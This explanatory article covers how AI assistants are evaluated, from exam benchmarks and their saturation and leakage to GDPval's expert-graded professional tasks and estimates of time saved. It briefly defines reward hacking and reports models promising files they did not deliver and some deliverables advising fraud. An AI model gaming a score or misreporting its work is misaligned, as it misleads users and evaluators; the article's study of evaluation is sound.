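# Testing AI assistants on real work and real use instead of exams

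## Why look for a replacement for exam-style scores?

A benchmark is a standard test that developers and outside researchers use to compare AI models. The best-known benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, resemble school or licensing exams. Each is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Most people, however, use assistants for practical tasks, such as drafting a letter or fixing a spreadsheet that no longer adds up.

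Two other kinds of evaluation start from those uses. In a work-sample evaluation, the model must produce a deliverable, such as a memo or slide deck, that a professional would hand over at work. A usage-grounded evaluation is based on records of how people use assistants, such as logged conversations or user ratings.

### What exams do well

MMLU is the usual example of an exam-style benchmark. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), the paper that introduced it, describes 15,908 multiple-choice questions across 57 tasks, from high-school psychology to professional medicine. A question of this type might ask for the acceleration of a ball thrown straight up, at the top of its flight, and offer four answers: zero, 9.8 metres per second squared upward, 9.8 metres per second squared downward, or a value that depends on the ball's mass. The downward answer is right because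 gravity still acts on the ball at the top. A few lines of code can mark the response.

Developers had good reasons to aim at scores like this. Marking costs almost nothing once someone has written the questions, and it doesn't depend on an examiner's taste. Two laboratories that run the same questions can compare their results. They can also compare models with people. The MMLU paper puts a 95th-percentile candidate in the US medical licensing exams at around 87%. Known answers also help with training. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recounts how OpenAI's researchers celebrated, about five years ago, when a model got 55% on a basic maths test on which children aged nine to 12 got 60%. The article attributes part of the later progress to the fact that mathematical answers are right or wrong, which lets a model learn from its mistakes.

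### Saturation

By 2023 OpenAI's best model scored highly on that maths test. A test is saturated when the leading models score too close to the maximum to tell them apart, and developers then need a new one.

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from nearly impossible for AI models to nearly solved in fourteen months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built the tier from research-level mathematics problems. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The model submits a short program that returns its answer and gets one point or none. At the launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the tier; Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction-market page from the same day, gives 6.25%, or three of 48 problems. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro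 had solved 15 of the 48, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. In June, Claude Fable 5 reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that had defeated every model, as henry (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. That score is equivalent to 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

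The test changed between the January and June figures. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Before the revision, a model that answered a problem correctly would have lost the point if the answer key was wrong, so some of the jump from 31% to 88% probably comes from better keys. Most of it does not, because even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to score on, GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 correct answers would have been only about half of the remaining 29.

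A score near the ceiling can also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, files and turn limit during a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments that tests how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in a proprietary harness and 62.7% in the benchmark's own neutral one. One of the main attractions of exams is that their scores can be compared, but that is true only when everyone runs the exam the same way.

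Saturation alone is a reason to write harder exams, and researchers keep writing them. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero, so scores have plenty of room to rise for now. But the test is no more like writing a letter or preparing a spreadsheet than earlier exams were, and tests based on samples of real work can saturate too.

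### Leaked questions

Language models learn from text that comes largely from the internet, where exam questions circulate. Some of MMLU's questions, for example, came from freely available practice material for professional exams. When a model's training text contains a test question and its answer, which researchers call contamination, the model can reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. Its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions of the same difficulty.

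Keeping the questions secret is the obvious defence against leakage, but someone always has access to them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI held back the other 20, which allows a rough check for leakage. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a write-up of an earlier round of testing, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs. Five were among the 20 held-back problems, so it solved a quarter of those and about a tenth of the problems OpenAI had access to. Leakage would have produced the opposite pattern, though eight solved problems are weak evidence.

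Keeping questions secret also prevents outsiders from catching mistakes in them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that the organization's AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems.

### Right answers and useful ones

The remaining complaint is that a correct answer may not help the person who asked the question, which would be true even if exams never saturated or leaked. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges that academic tests pushed model reasoning forward but finds that they often fall short of the tasks many people handle in everyday work.

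Even in mathematics, the subject best suited to exams, there can be a wide gap between exam scores and usefulness in real work. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a project that sets research problems to AI systems, had thirty expert reviewers grade anonymised solutions for exposition and attribution as well as correctness. The best system solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its responses received negative average scores, which the organisers attributed to weak exposition. The reviewers found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. A test that checked only final answers would have missed these weaknesses, which a mathematician trying to build on the proofs would soon have noticed.

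Helpfulness here means how much better off an assistant leaves its user at what they were trying to do. Nobody can measure that directly, certainly not for millions of users, so evaluators rely on a proxy, which is something they can measure in its place. An exam score is one proxy, and a reviewer's verdict on a memo is another.

Goodhart's law says that a proxy that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people aim at the proxy. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. For example, a model that knows a lot of medicine will usually do well on a medical exam, so the score is fair evidence of medical knowledge as long as developers ignore the exam. Once they choose training data and model versions by their effect on the score, it will rise by whatever route is easiest, and some routes, such as drilling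 the question format, don't help patients. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model or its developer raises a score in ways that don't improve, or that harm, what the score stands for. Goodhart's law applies equally to other proxies, such as ratings from a panel of experts who prefer tidy slides.

### Sampling the job or sampling the requests

Work-sample and usage-grounded evaluations are both meant to track helpfulness more closely than exam-style scores do, but they draw on different tasks. Designers of a work-sample evaluation start with an occupation and choose tasks based on what people in it produce, as OpenAI did for GDPval, its test of deliverables from 44 occupations. These can include tasks nobody has ever given to an assistant. A usage-grounded evaluation samples the requests people make to assistants. It includes requests that no list of occupational tasks contains, such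 as a homework question or help with a difficult message to a sister, but it misses whatever people have not yet thought to ask.

Psychologists who study hiring had worked for decades on the idea of testing people with samples of the job before anyone applied it to AI. *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991) traces the theory to Wernimont and Campbell, who argued in 1968 that employers were using tests as signs of a general disposition when they could be observing samples of the behaviour they wanted. Asher and Sciarrino added in 1974 that a test should predict performance better the more closely it corresponds, point for point, to the job.

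Some early results fitted the theory. In a 1972 study that Smith describes, Campion had maintenance mechanics do tasks such as installing pulleys and repairing a gearbox. Their results correlated with their supervisors' ratings, while none of the written tests showed a significant correlation. Inskeep's 1971 study of sewing-machine operators did not fit. His three tests were almost identical to parts of the actual work, even using a real production machine geared to run slowly, and were scored by the time taken. The operators were paid piece rates, so if the tests had worked, test times would have had a strong negative correlation with earnings. The three correlations were −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08. Piece-rate earnings may have been a poor measure of performance, but Inskeep offered no explanation.

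Later reviewers pooled many such studies. They compared selection tests by their validity coefficients, the correlation between test scores and job performance, which supervisors usually rate. A coefficient of 0 means the test predicts nothing, and 1 would mean perfect prediction. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, ranked work samples highest. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, reexamined the evidence and got lower figures.

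| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Squaring a coefficient gives the share of the variation in job performance that the test accounts for. For work samples, that share fell from about 29% to 11%.

The figures for work samples and cognitive tests fell by similar amounts, but for different reasons. The observed correlation for cognitive tests was 0.28. Analysts raised it to 0.36 to allow for unreliable supervisor ratings, then to 0.51 to allow for range restriction, which shrinks correlations because people who already have the job differ less from one another than applicants do. Sackett and colleagues dropped this second adjustment, arguing that it was far too large for studies of existing staff. The work-sample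 figure had never included such an adjustment. It fell because they replaced an old review with a newer one covering 54 studies, in which the average observed correlation was 0.26, or 0.33 after allowing for unreliable performance measures.

The revision is disputed. *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* (Bobko, Roth and colleagues, 2025) calls the new ranking "flawed and misleading", mainly because it compares figures that include a range-restriction adjustment with figures that do not. *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2025) rejects the criticism. Whoever is right about the ranking, the dispute gives little support to the old figure for work samples, because Sackett's team got 0.36 when they did apply an adjustment in a sensitivity check.

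Job knowledge tests, which are exams, now rank above work samples as predictors of job performance. This complicates the case for retiring exams. The 0.40 applies to tests written for the specific job, however, and knowledge tests unrelated to the job did worse. In a 2023 follow-up, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues concluded that measures specific to a job predict better on average than measures of general traits, and cited newer data that put cognitive tests at only 0.23. Relevance to the job therefore seems to help, but a test can resemble the job and still predict performance poorly, so its predictions need to be checked.

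Checking whether a test score predicts job performance requires measuring performance on the job itself, rather than giving a second test. In a 1982 review discussed by Smith, Robertson and Kandola found a median correlation of 0.75 when one simulated decision exercise was used to predict results in another. They warned that a figure like that may show only that two similar tests agree. The same caution applies when two AI evaluations rank models in the same order.

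### How evaluators score a deliverable

Many memos can be good, so a grader cannot mark one against an answer key. The simplest alternative is a pairwise comparison, in which a judge sees two outputs for the same task and decides which is better, or calls a tie. The win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins, and it depends on how ties are counted. A model with 30 wins, 18 ties and 52 losses has a win rate of 30% if ties count for nothing, 39% if each counts as half a win and 48% if each counts as a win.

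A rubric breaks the judgment into a list of weighted criteria, written for one task, that a grader checks a response against. Whoever sets the weights decides what counts as good work. For a memo on ending a lease, the rubric might give five points for the correct notice period, three for spotting the penalty clause and one for a clear subject line. A memo that misses only the penalty clause would get six points out of nine.

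Expert judges are slow and expensive, so developers often replace them with an automated grader, an AI model that judges outputs. Researchers test such a grader by measuring its inter-rater agreement with people, which is how often the grader and a person reach the same verdict on the same output.

When many models meet in many pairwise comparisons, evaluators often condense the results into Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the expected win rate of A against B is

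E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

with a tie counting as half a win. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 121 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.3025)), or about 67%, which is odds of two to one. A lead of 400 points gives 91%.

In the chess version, each result changes a player's rating by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, E is the expected win rate, and K is a constant that sets the step size. With K at 32, a favourite with a 121-point lead gains about 11 points for a win and loses about 21 for a loss, so its rating holds steady if it wins two times out of three. AI leaderboards often fit all the ratings at once from the full set of comparisons, but a gap means the same thing. Only the gaps are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave each expected win rate unchanged. A model can therefore lead the table by 121 points even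 if no model on it has written a memo good enough to send.

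## How does GDPval turn professional work into a test?

GDPval is OpenAI's collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task pairs a request with the deliverable that an experienced professional produced. A model gets the same request, and other professionals from that occupation compare its deliverable with the human one. OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 and published 220 of the tasks, known as the gold subset. The scores below are based on this subset unless stated otherwise. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues explain the method in *GDPval*, a paper that the machine-learning conference ICLR published in 2026. The published version differs from the October 2025 preprint in a few significant places.

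### Choosing the occupations

GDPval is named after gross domestic product, which OpenAI also used to choose what to test. It first selected the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024: real estate, government, manufacturing, professional services, health care, finance, retail trade, wholesale trade and information. Within each sector, it picked the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, except in retail trade, where it picked four.

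Total wages depend on both how many people do a job and how much each of them earns. OpenAI's list therefore includes order clerks, concierges and recreation workers alongside lawyers and financial managers. OpenAI assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, so private detectives are listed under retail trade.

To decide what counted as mostly digital, the researchers used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation and rates their relevance, importance and frequency. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label each task as digital or not, and they used the O*NET ratings as weights. If task i has weight w_i, and d_i is 1 for a digital task and 0 for any other, an occupation qualified when

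Σ w_i d_i / Σ w_i ≥ 0.6

An imaginary building inspector has three tasks: writing reports (weight 4), answering emails (weight 1) and inspecting sites (weight 5). The first two are digital, but they make up only 5 of the total weight of 10, so the occupation scores 50% and fails.

GDPval includes registered nurses, but only the work they can do at a computer, such as writing a care plan. To check GPT-4o's labels, the researchers compared them with a classification of work that the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor published in 2011. Occupations with more digital tasks also had more non-routine cognitive work and less routine and manual work. This supports the overall pattern, though it can't show that any particular label is right.

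The 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) object to this way of choosing occupations, calling it a mistake to build a general-purpose benchmark on GDP shares or the O*NET taxonomy. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can use the strongest models profitably, and their own benchmark deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Their argument is a good one for tracking the most capable models, but leaving out government and real estate would be odd in a test of whether an assistant would help at an ordinary office job.

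### From a request to a finished file

OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years of experience in their occupation and an average of 14. Most were in the United States, Britain or Canada. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and about one in ten did. Models are therefore compared with a selected group of people who are probably better at their jobs than the typical worker.

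Each expert wrote tasks based on their work experience and supplied the deliverables. Some deliverables are real work and others are close reconstructions, and the experts replaced confidential details with fictional ones. OpenAI's models screened every submission for missing files, poor fit with the occupation, and tasks that looked like they would take only five minutes. Then a human generalist checked the task against the project's rules, a reviewer from the occupation judged whether it was typical of the job, and a third reviewer sent it back for changes until it met the standard. Each task had at least three human reviews, and the average was five.

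The occupational reviewer also had to confirm that a colleague could complete the task using only the material provided. This requirement makes the test fair, but it excludes jobs in which much of the work is finding out what the client wants.

Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster for *GDPval* prints in full one of the published tasks, which is for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club offers a secondary membership that lets new or prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The concierge must write a standard operating procedure, as a PDF, that shows the other concierges how to enter reservations for these members. It has to list every step and every system involved, include screenshots, look professionally branded and work both in print and on screen. Two Word documents come with the request, one with the steps and the other with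 the screenshots.

An experienced concierge has already done the part of this task that depends on knowing the club, because the first attachment explains how the reservation software works. The model still has to do the real work of putting the steps in a usable order, matching each picture to the right step and laying out a document that a new colleague could follow, which many people would gladly hand over.

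Patwardhan and colleagues give three averages for how long a GDPval task takes: 7 hours in their introduction, 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in their cost analysis and 9.49 hours in a table of task characteristics. The first two agree after rounding, but the third is about 40% higher, even though it describes the same 220 tasks. All three rely on estimates rather than timed work. The difference may come from whose estimates went into each average, since task writers reported their own times and other experts also rated each task's length. The 404-minute figure is the one to use because the paper's estimates of time saved are based on it. The median in the table is 5 hours and the longest task takes 100, so a few very long tasks pull the average up.

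### Blind comparison by experts

The graders were experts from the relevant occupation. Each saw the request, the reference files and a set of unlabelled deliverables, ranked the deliverables by how well they met the request, and explained the ranking in writing. A comparison took over an hour on average. For each model, the researchers collected three outputs for each of the 220 tasks and had three experts grade each output, which makes 9 × 220 = 1,980 comparisons. At an hour each, that is about a full working year of expert time per model. Because grading takes so much time, OpenAI also built an automated grader, though it still recommends human experts.

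The comparison was supposed to be blind, and the researchers removed model names from the filenames. But they didn't change the style or content of the work, and either could reveal the model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who recognises a machine's work might mark it down out of distrust, or up because it is impressive for a machine. Asking graders to guess which deliverable was the human one would be a simple way to find out how often this could happen.

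The models also worked under different conditions. The researchers ran OpenAI's models with web search, a tool for running code and a set of preinstalled software libraries. They ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their developers' own apps, partly because the apps handled files better. It was reasonable to try to get the best out of each model, but the ranking therefore compares the models together with the software around them.

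### The 2025 results

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first among the seven models tested, with 47.6% of its deliverables winning or tying against the human ones. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) called this "just over half" in the first preprint of *GDPval*, but describe it as just under half of the tasks in the ICLR version.

OpenAI's own models had improved quickly, from 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, to 39.0% for GPT-5, released in summer 2025. These figures probably include ties, although the appendix that contains them defines them as outright wins. OpenAI later reported a nearly identical score for GPT-5, 38.8%, alongside newer results that count ties.

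Counting ties together with wins also puts parity with experts above 50%, the line the poster uses. If a model wins as often as it loses and 10% of comparisons are ties, it wins 45% and loses 45%, so its score is 55%. In general, parity is at (1 + t) / 2, where t is the share of ties. A model that scores 50% therefore loses more often than it wins if there are any ties. Epoch AI notes that the public GDPval leaderboard also reports a wins-only figure.

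Scores varied a good deal with the type of work. The best models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade. Models succeeded most often on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their success rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. Scores also varied by file format. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on PowerPoint files, 46% on PDFs and 14% on plain text, while GPT-5 had 22% on plain text. The Decoder calls these only "win rates", which may or may not include ties.

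Systems trained mainly on text did worst when the deliverable was text, which is odd. GDPval cautions that the plain-text tasks differ from the others in occupation and type, so format may not be the cause. Another possibility is that graders gave Claude some credit for attractive slides, which a plain-text answer could not receive. Graders specifically praised its formatting and slide layout.

### Why models lost

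The graders' written explanations gave the researchers a way to find out what went wrong. They read through the explanations, settled on three broad kinds of fault and had a model sort the rest. Adding up the detailed categories in their table gives these shares of all samples:

| Fault | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions not followed | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
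| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Gemini and Grok often promised files they didn't deliver, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. Factual errors look rare for every model, but they are the hardest fault to spot because a wrong figure deep in a spreadsheet is less obvious than a missing file. The last row of the table is therefore best read as a minimum.

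The two versions of the paper explain the losses differently. The preprint attributes GPT-5's losses mainly to formatting and reports that it had the fewest problems following instructions, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost mostly because they didn't follow them. The ICLR version groups Claude with GPT-5 as the better instruction-followers but still describes instruction-following as a particular strength of GPT-5. The detailed table doesn't support this, because GPT-5 has slightly more instruction-following faults than Claude, and more instruction-following faults than formatting faults. Sorting free-text explanations into categories evidently leaves room for judgment, so small differences between the top two models probably don't mean much.

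The named faults also explain only part of the losses. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, but the faults in its column of the table add up to 18%. In most of the remaining losses, presumably, there was no specific fault and the grader just thought the human did better work.

The researchers also measured how bad the losses were by having other experts from the occupation rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning that using the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong, as with a mistaken diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. About 29%, including the catastrophic ones, were bad or worse, meaning the work was not fit for use. In another 23%, the experts disagreed with the original verdict and judged the model's work better than the human's. The remaining ratings, a little under half and the largest group, were for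 work that was acceptable but weaker than the human's.

Adding that 23% to GPT-5's wins would overstate its performance, because the researchers regraded only its losses. Experts often disagree about the same pair of documents, so regrading the wins would have turned some of them into losses. The regrading is better evidence of how unreliable a single verdict is than of how good GPT-5 was.

The catastrophic cases matter despite being rare. If GPT-5 lost 61% of the time and 3% of those losses were catastrophic, then roughly one deliverable in 55 was dangerous to use. A win rate counts such a deliverable as one loss, the same as a memo that lacked some detail. Two models could therefore have identical scores and be very different to work with, if one loses because its work is dull and the other because it recommends fraud.

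Some of GPT-5's faults were easy to fix. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares where a character failed to display, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. The researchers wrote a general prompt that told it to avoid unusual characters, keep its text short, and convert every page or slide to an image and look at it before submitting. They also let it fetch web pages and had a second copy of GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%. The model looked at its own work in 97% of runs, up from 15%.

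These changes raised the rate at which experts preferred GPT-5's work by about five percentage points. Giving models more time to reason helped by a similar amount, up to 6.1 points for GPT-5 and 4.3 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. An ordinary user could therefore get better work from the same model, but only if they knew to ask it to check its slides.

### Scores since 2025

In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat experts 70.9% of the time, Fortune (2025) reported. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives GPT-5's score on the same test as 38.8%. Human experts judged GPT-5.2's work, according to AINews. By April 2026, several models had scored above 80%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

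| Reported | Model | Wins or ties against experts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The rise from under half to about 85% in seven months is too large for the harness or noisy graders to explain, since a better prompt and extra attempts had added only five points for GPT-5. But they could explain the order within the top group, where GPT-5.5 Pro, the version OpenAI sells for harder work, scored 2.6 points below plain GPT-5.5.

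The judges may also have changed. Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, told a European Central Bank forum in June 2026 that the newest models did as well as people or better in about 80% of cases. According to ECO's *IA faz tarefas de escritório melhor que humanos em 80% dos casos* (2026), he said the judge was either a human or an automatic grader. He added that the figure covers selected white-collar tasks, not whole professions.

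A GDPval score against a fixed set of human deliverables can't go above 100%, and by April the leading models were within a few points of one another. Patwardhan and colleagues had expected the test to resist saturation. They argued that a win rate has no upper limit because evaluators can keep replacing the human deliverables with work from stronger models. Evaluators can do this, but the score would then rank models only against one another, as Elo ratings do.

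OpenAI seems to have moved from GDPval to harder tasks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* pointed out that GDPval was missing from the model's launch materials in September 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported results on "GDPval v2", an internal benchmark of long, complex workflows drawn from real projects in sectors such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the models OpenAI tested, 6.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra, while generating 22% less text. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, scored 5.3 points above its predecessor.

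Those gains can't be added to the scores in the table because the tasks are different. Outsiders can rerun the gold subset and read its tasks, but GDPval v2 is an internal test, so for now only OpenAI can check what a win on it means.

OpenAI still uses the original test. *The demand for frontier intelligence*, which it published in December 2026, sorted GDPval tasks by business department to compare GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 did better overall, but its lead varied by department.

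### How representative are the tasks?

Patwardhan and colleagues write that GDPval covers the majority of the work activities that O*NET tracks for its 44 occupations. O*NET describes work both in broad activities, such as getting information, and in much more specific tasks. The gold subset covers 26 of the 41 broad activities (63%) but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks (14%).

With five test items per occupation, the figure could hardly be much higher. The full set is six times as large and presumably covers more, but the 2025 results come from the gold subset, which is the part outsiders can run. A finding that a model matches lawyers half the time is therefore based on five assignments that stand in for the whole profession.

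Those five assignments count as much as any other occupation's five, so concierges have the same weight in the overall score as software developers or registered nurses, though far fewer people work as concierges. The selection of occupations reflects the economy, but the score is not an average over the economy's work. Experts rated the individual tasks as highly representative, with an average of 4.5 out of 5. Those ratings are evidence that each task is realistic, but not that the tasks as a whole resemble anyone's working week.

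GDPval deliberately leaves out much of that week, including physical work and anything that depends on personal data, proprietary software, extensive unwritten know-how or talking to other people. The abstract of the ICLR version (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2026) is more precise about this than the preprint's, with "knowledge-work tasks" in place of "tasks".

Every task is also one-shot, meaning the model gets the request once and hands in its work without any further exchange with the client. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who might need to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help. In GDPval, somebody has already made that decision. The graders rated 89% of the gold requests as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real life. However, the GDPval paper lists the precise instructions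 among the test's limitations, because working out what a task involves often takes effort.

GDPval tested GPT-5 on rewritten requests that left out details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. The new prompts averaged 42% of the original length. Expert graders rated the model's work lower on these prompts, and it had particular trouble working out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its scores don't match those in the main results.

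The experiment probably exaggerates how much worse the model does than a person would. The human deliverables came from experts who had written the tasks and knew the whole situation, and nobody seems to have asked other professionals to work from the shortened requests. Some of those professionals would also have guessed wrong about the format. Outside a test, though, most would have sent a short email to ask, and GDPval doesn't credit a person or a model for asking.

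Newer models may still have this problem. GPT-6.2 Astra had just led OpenAI's tests on GDPval v2 when the blogger thezvi collected reactions to it in November 2026. thezvi concluded that the model solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's reading of scattered and sometimes contradictory comments, and several of the users quoted were delighted with the model.

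## How much time would a given win rate save?

OpenAI announced GDPval with a figure for speed as well as one for quality. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models could finish the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI’s GDPval LLM benchmark* quotes OpenAI's caveat that the estimate reflects "pure model inference time and API billing rates", meaning the time a model spends producing its answer and the price developers pay for it. The estimate excludes checking the work, asking again and fitting the result into the rest of the job.

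A model's running time is a poor guide to how much time it saves, because the fastest model can also produce the worst work. GPT-4o was 327 times faster than an expert and GPT-5 was 90 times faster, but a professional who tried GPT-4o first would on average have finished later than one who worked without it. Patwardhan and colleagues show why in an appendix that also counts the professional's own time.

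### Try once, then fix it

Suppose a professional gives a task to a model, reviews what comes back, and does the whole task herself if the result isn't good enough. On average this takes

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's running time, R is her review time, w is the model's win rate against experts and H is the time she would need to do the task alone. She always spends M + R. With probability 1 − w, she then spends H as well.

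For GPT-5, H averaged 404 minutes, R averaged 109 and w was 39%. Dividing 404 by 90 gives an M of about 4.5 minutes. The expected time is therefore

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. The professional saves about 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours.

She could also keep asking until she gets something good enough. If every attempt has the same chance of success, she needs 1/w attempts on average, so the expected time is (M + R)/w. For GPT-5 that comes to 291 minutes, a speed-up of 1.39 times. Patwardhan and colleagues give these speed-ups for four OpenAI models:

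| Model | Win rate | Running time only | Try once, then redo | Keep trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The time saved is H minus the expected time for one try, or wH − (M + R). This is positive only if w is greater than (M + R)/H. With GPT-5's figures, the break-even win rate is 113.5/404, or about 28%, and each percentage point above it saves about four minutes per task. The threshold is the same for someone who keeps trying. GPT-4o is so far below it that retrying loses more time than a single try. A professional would need eight attempts on average and would spend nearly 15 hours running and reviewing them.

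Even a model that won every time would leave the professional 109 minutes of review, which limits the speed-up to 404/113.5, or about 3.6 times. Making that model instantaneous would raise the limit only to 3.7 times. Once a model wins most of the time, making its work easier to check therefore helps the professional more than delivering it sooner.

Cost follows much the same pattern. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task to run, compared with $86 for the review and $361 for an expert working alone. Trying the model once lowers the expected cost to about $307, and making it free would save less than another dollar. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) similarly tells finance chiefs that a model with cheaper tokens, the units of text that developers pay for, may need more attempts, more time or more human review.

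Win rates have risen a lot since GPT-5. If GPT-5.5's win rate of 84.9% is put into the formula with GPT-5's other figures, the speed-up would be 2.3 times for one try and 3.0 times for repeated tries. But newer models may also take longer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that the model worked at more than 11 times the speed of experts, which allows a running time (M) of up to 37 minutes if the experts' time (H) was still 404 minutes. With M at 37, GPT-5.5's speed-up for one try falls to just under 2 times, and the break-even win rate rises to 36%.

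Ties also matter more than they used to. OpenAI gives GPT-5 a win rate of 38.8% with ties and 35.5% without, but gives GPT-5.2 70.9% with ties and 49.8% without. With a 37-minute running time, counting ties raises GPT-5.2's speed-up from about 1.2 to about 1.5. Counting them seems right for this purpose, because nobody needs to redo work that is as good as an expert's.

### Which way the assumptions lean

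Under the formula, an expert discards the model's work and starts again whenever it loses the comparison. This understates the saving, because few people would redo a whole slide deck when only two slides need changing. If fixing a losing deliverable took half as long as doing the task from scratch, GPT-5's speed-up would rise from 1.12 to 1.7.

Many losing deliverables don't need repair. Experts rated 29% of GPT-5's losses unfit for use, which is only about 18% of everything it produced. A professional who kept all the usable work would have been about 2.2 times as fast as one working alone. But more than a quarter of the time, she would have handed in something weaker than an expert's version, so part of that gain would come from accepting lower quality.

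The formula counts the time spent reviewing the model's work but not the human's. This also understates the saving, because supervisors often check their staff's work too. If every human deliverable needed the same 109 minutes of review, GPT-5's speed-up would be 1.2 and the break-even win rate would drop to 22%.

Repeated tries are less promising than the formula suggests, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, four times on each of the 220 gold tasks. It won or tied on about 58% of them in the main run. If attempts were independent at that rate, the verdicts on the first two would have matched about 51% of the time, but they matched 78% of the time. This implies that a second attempt at a failed task succeeded only about 27% of the time, slightly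 below GPT-5's break-even rate, so it would not have been worth reviewing.

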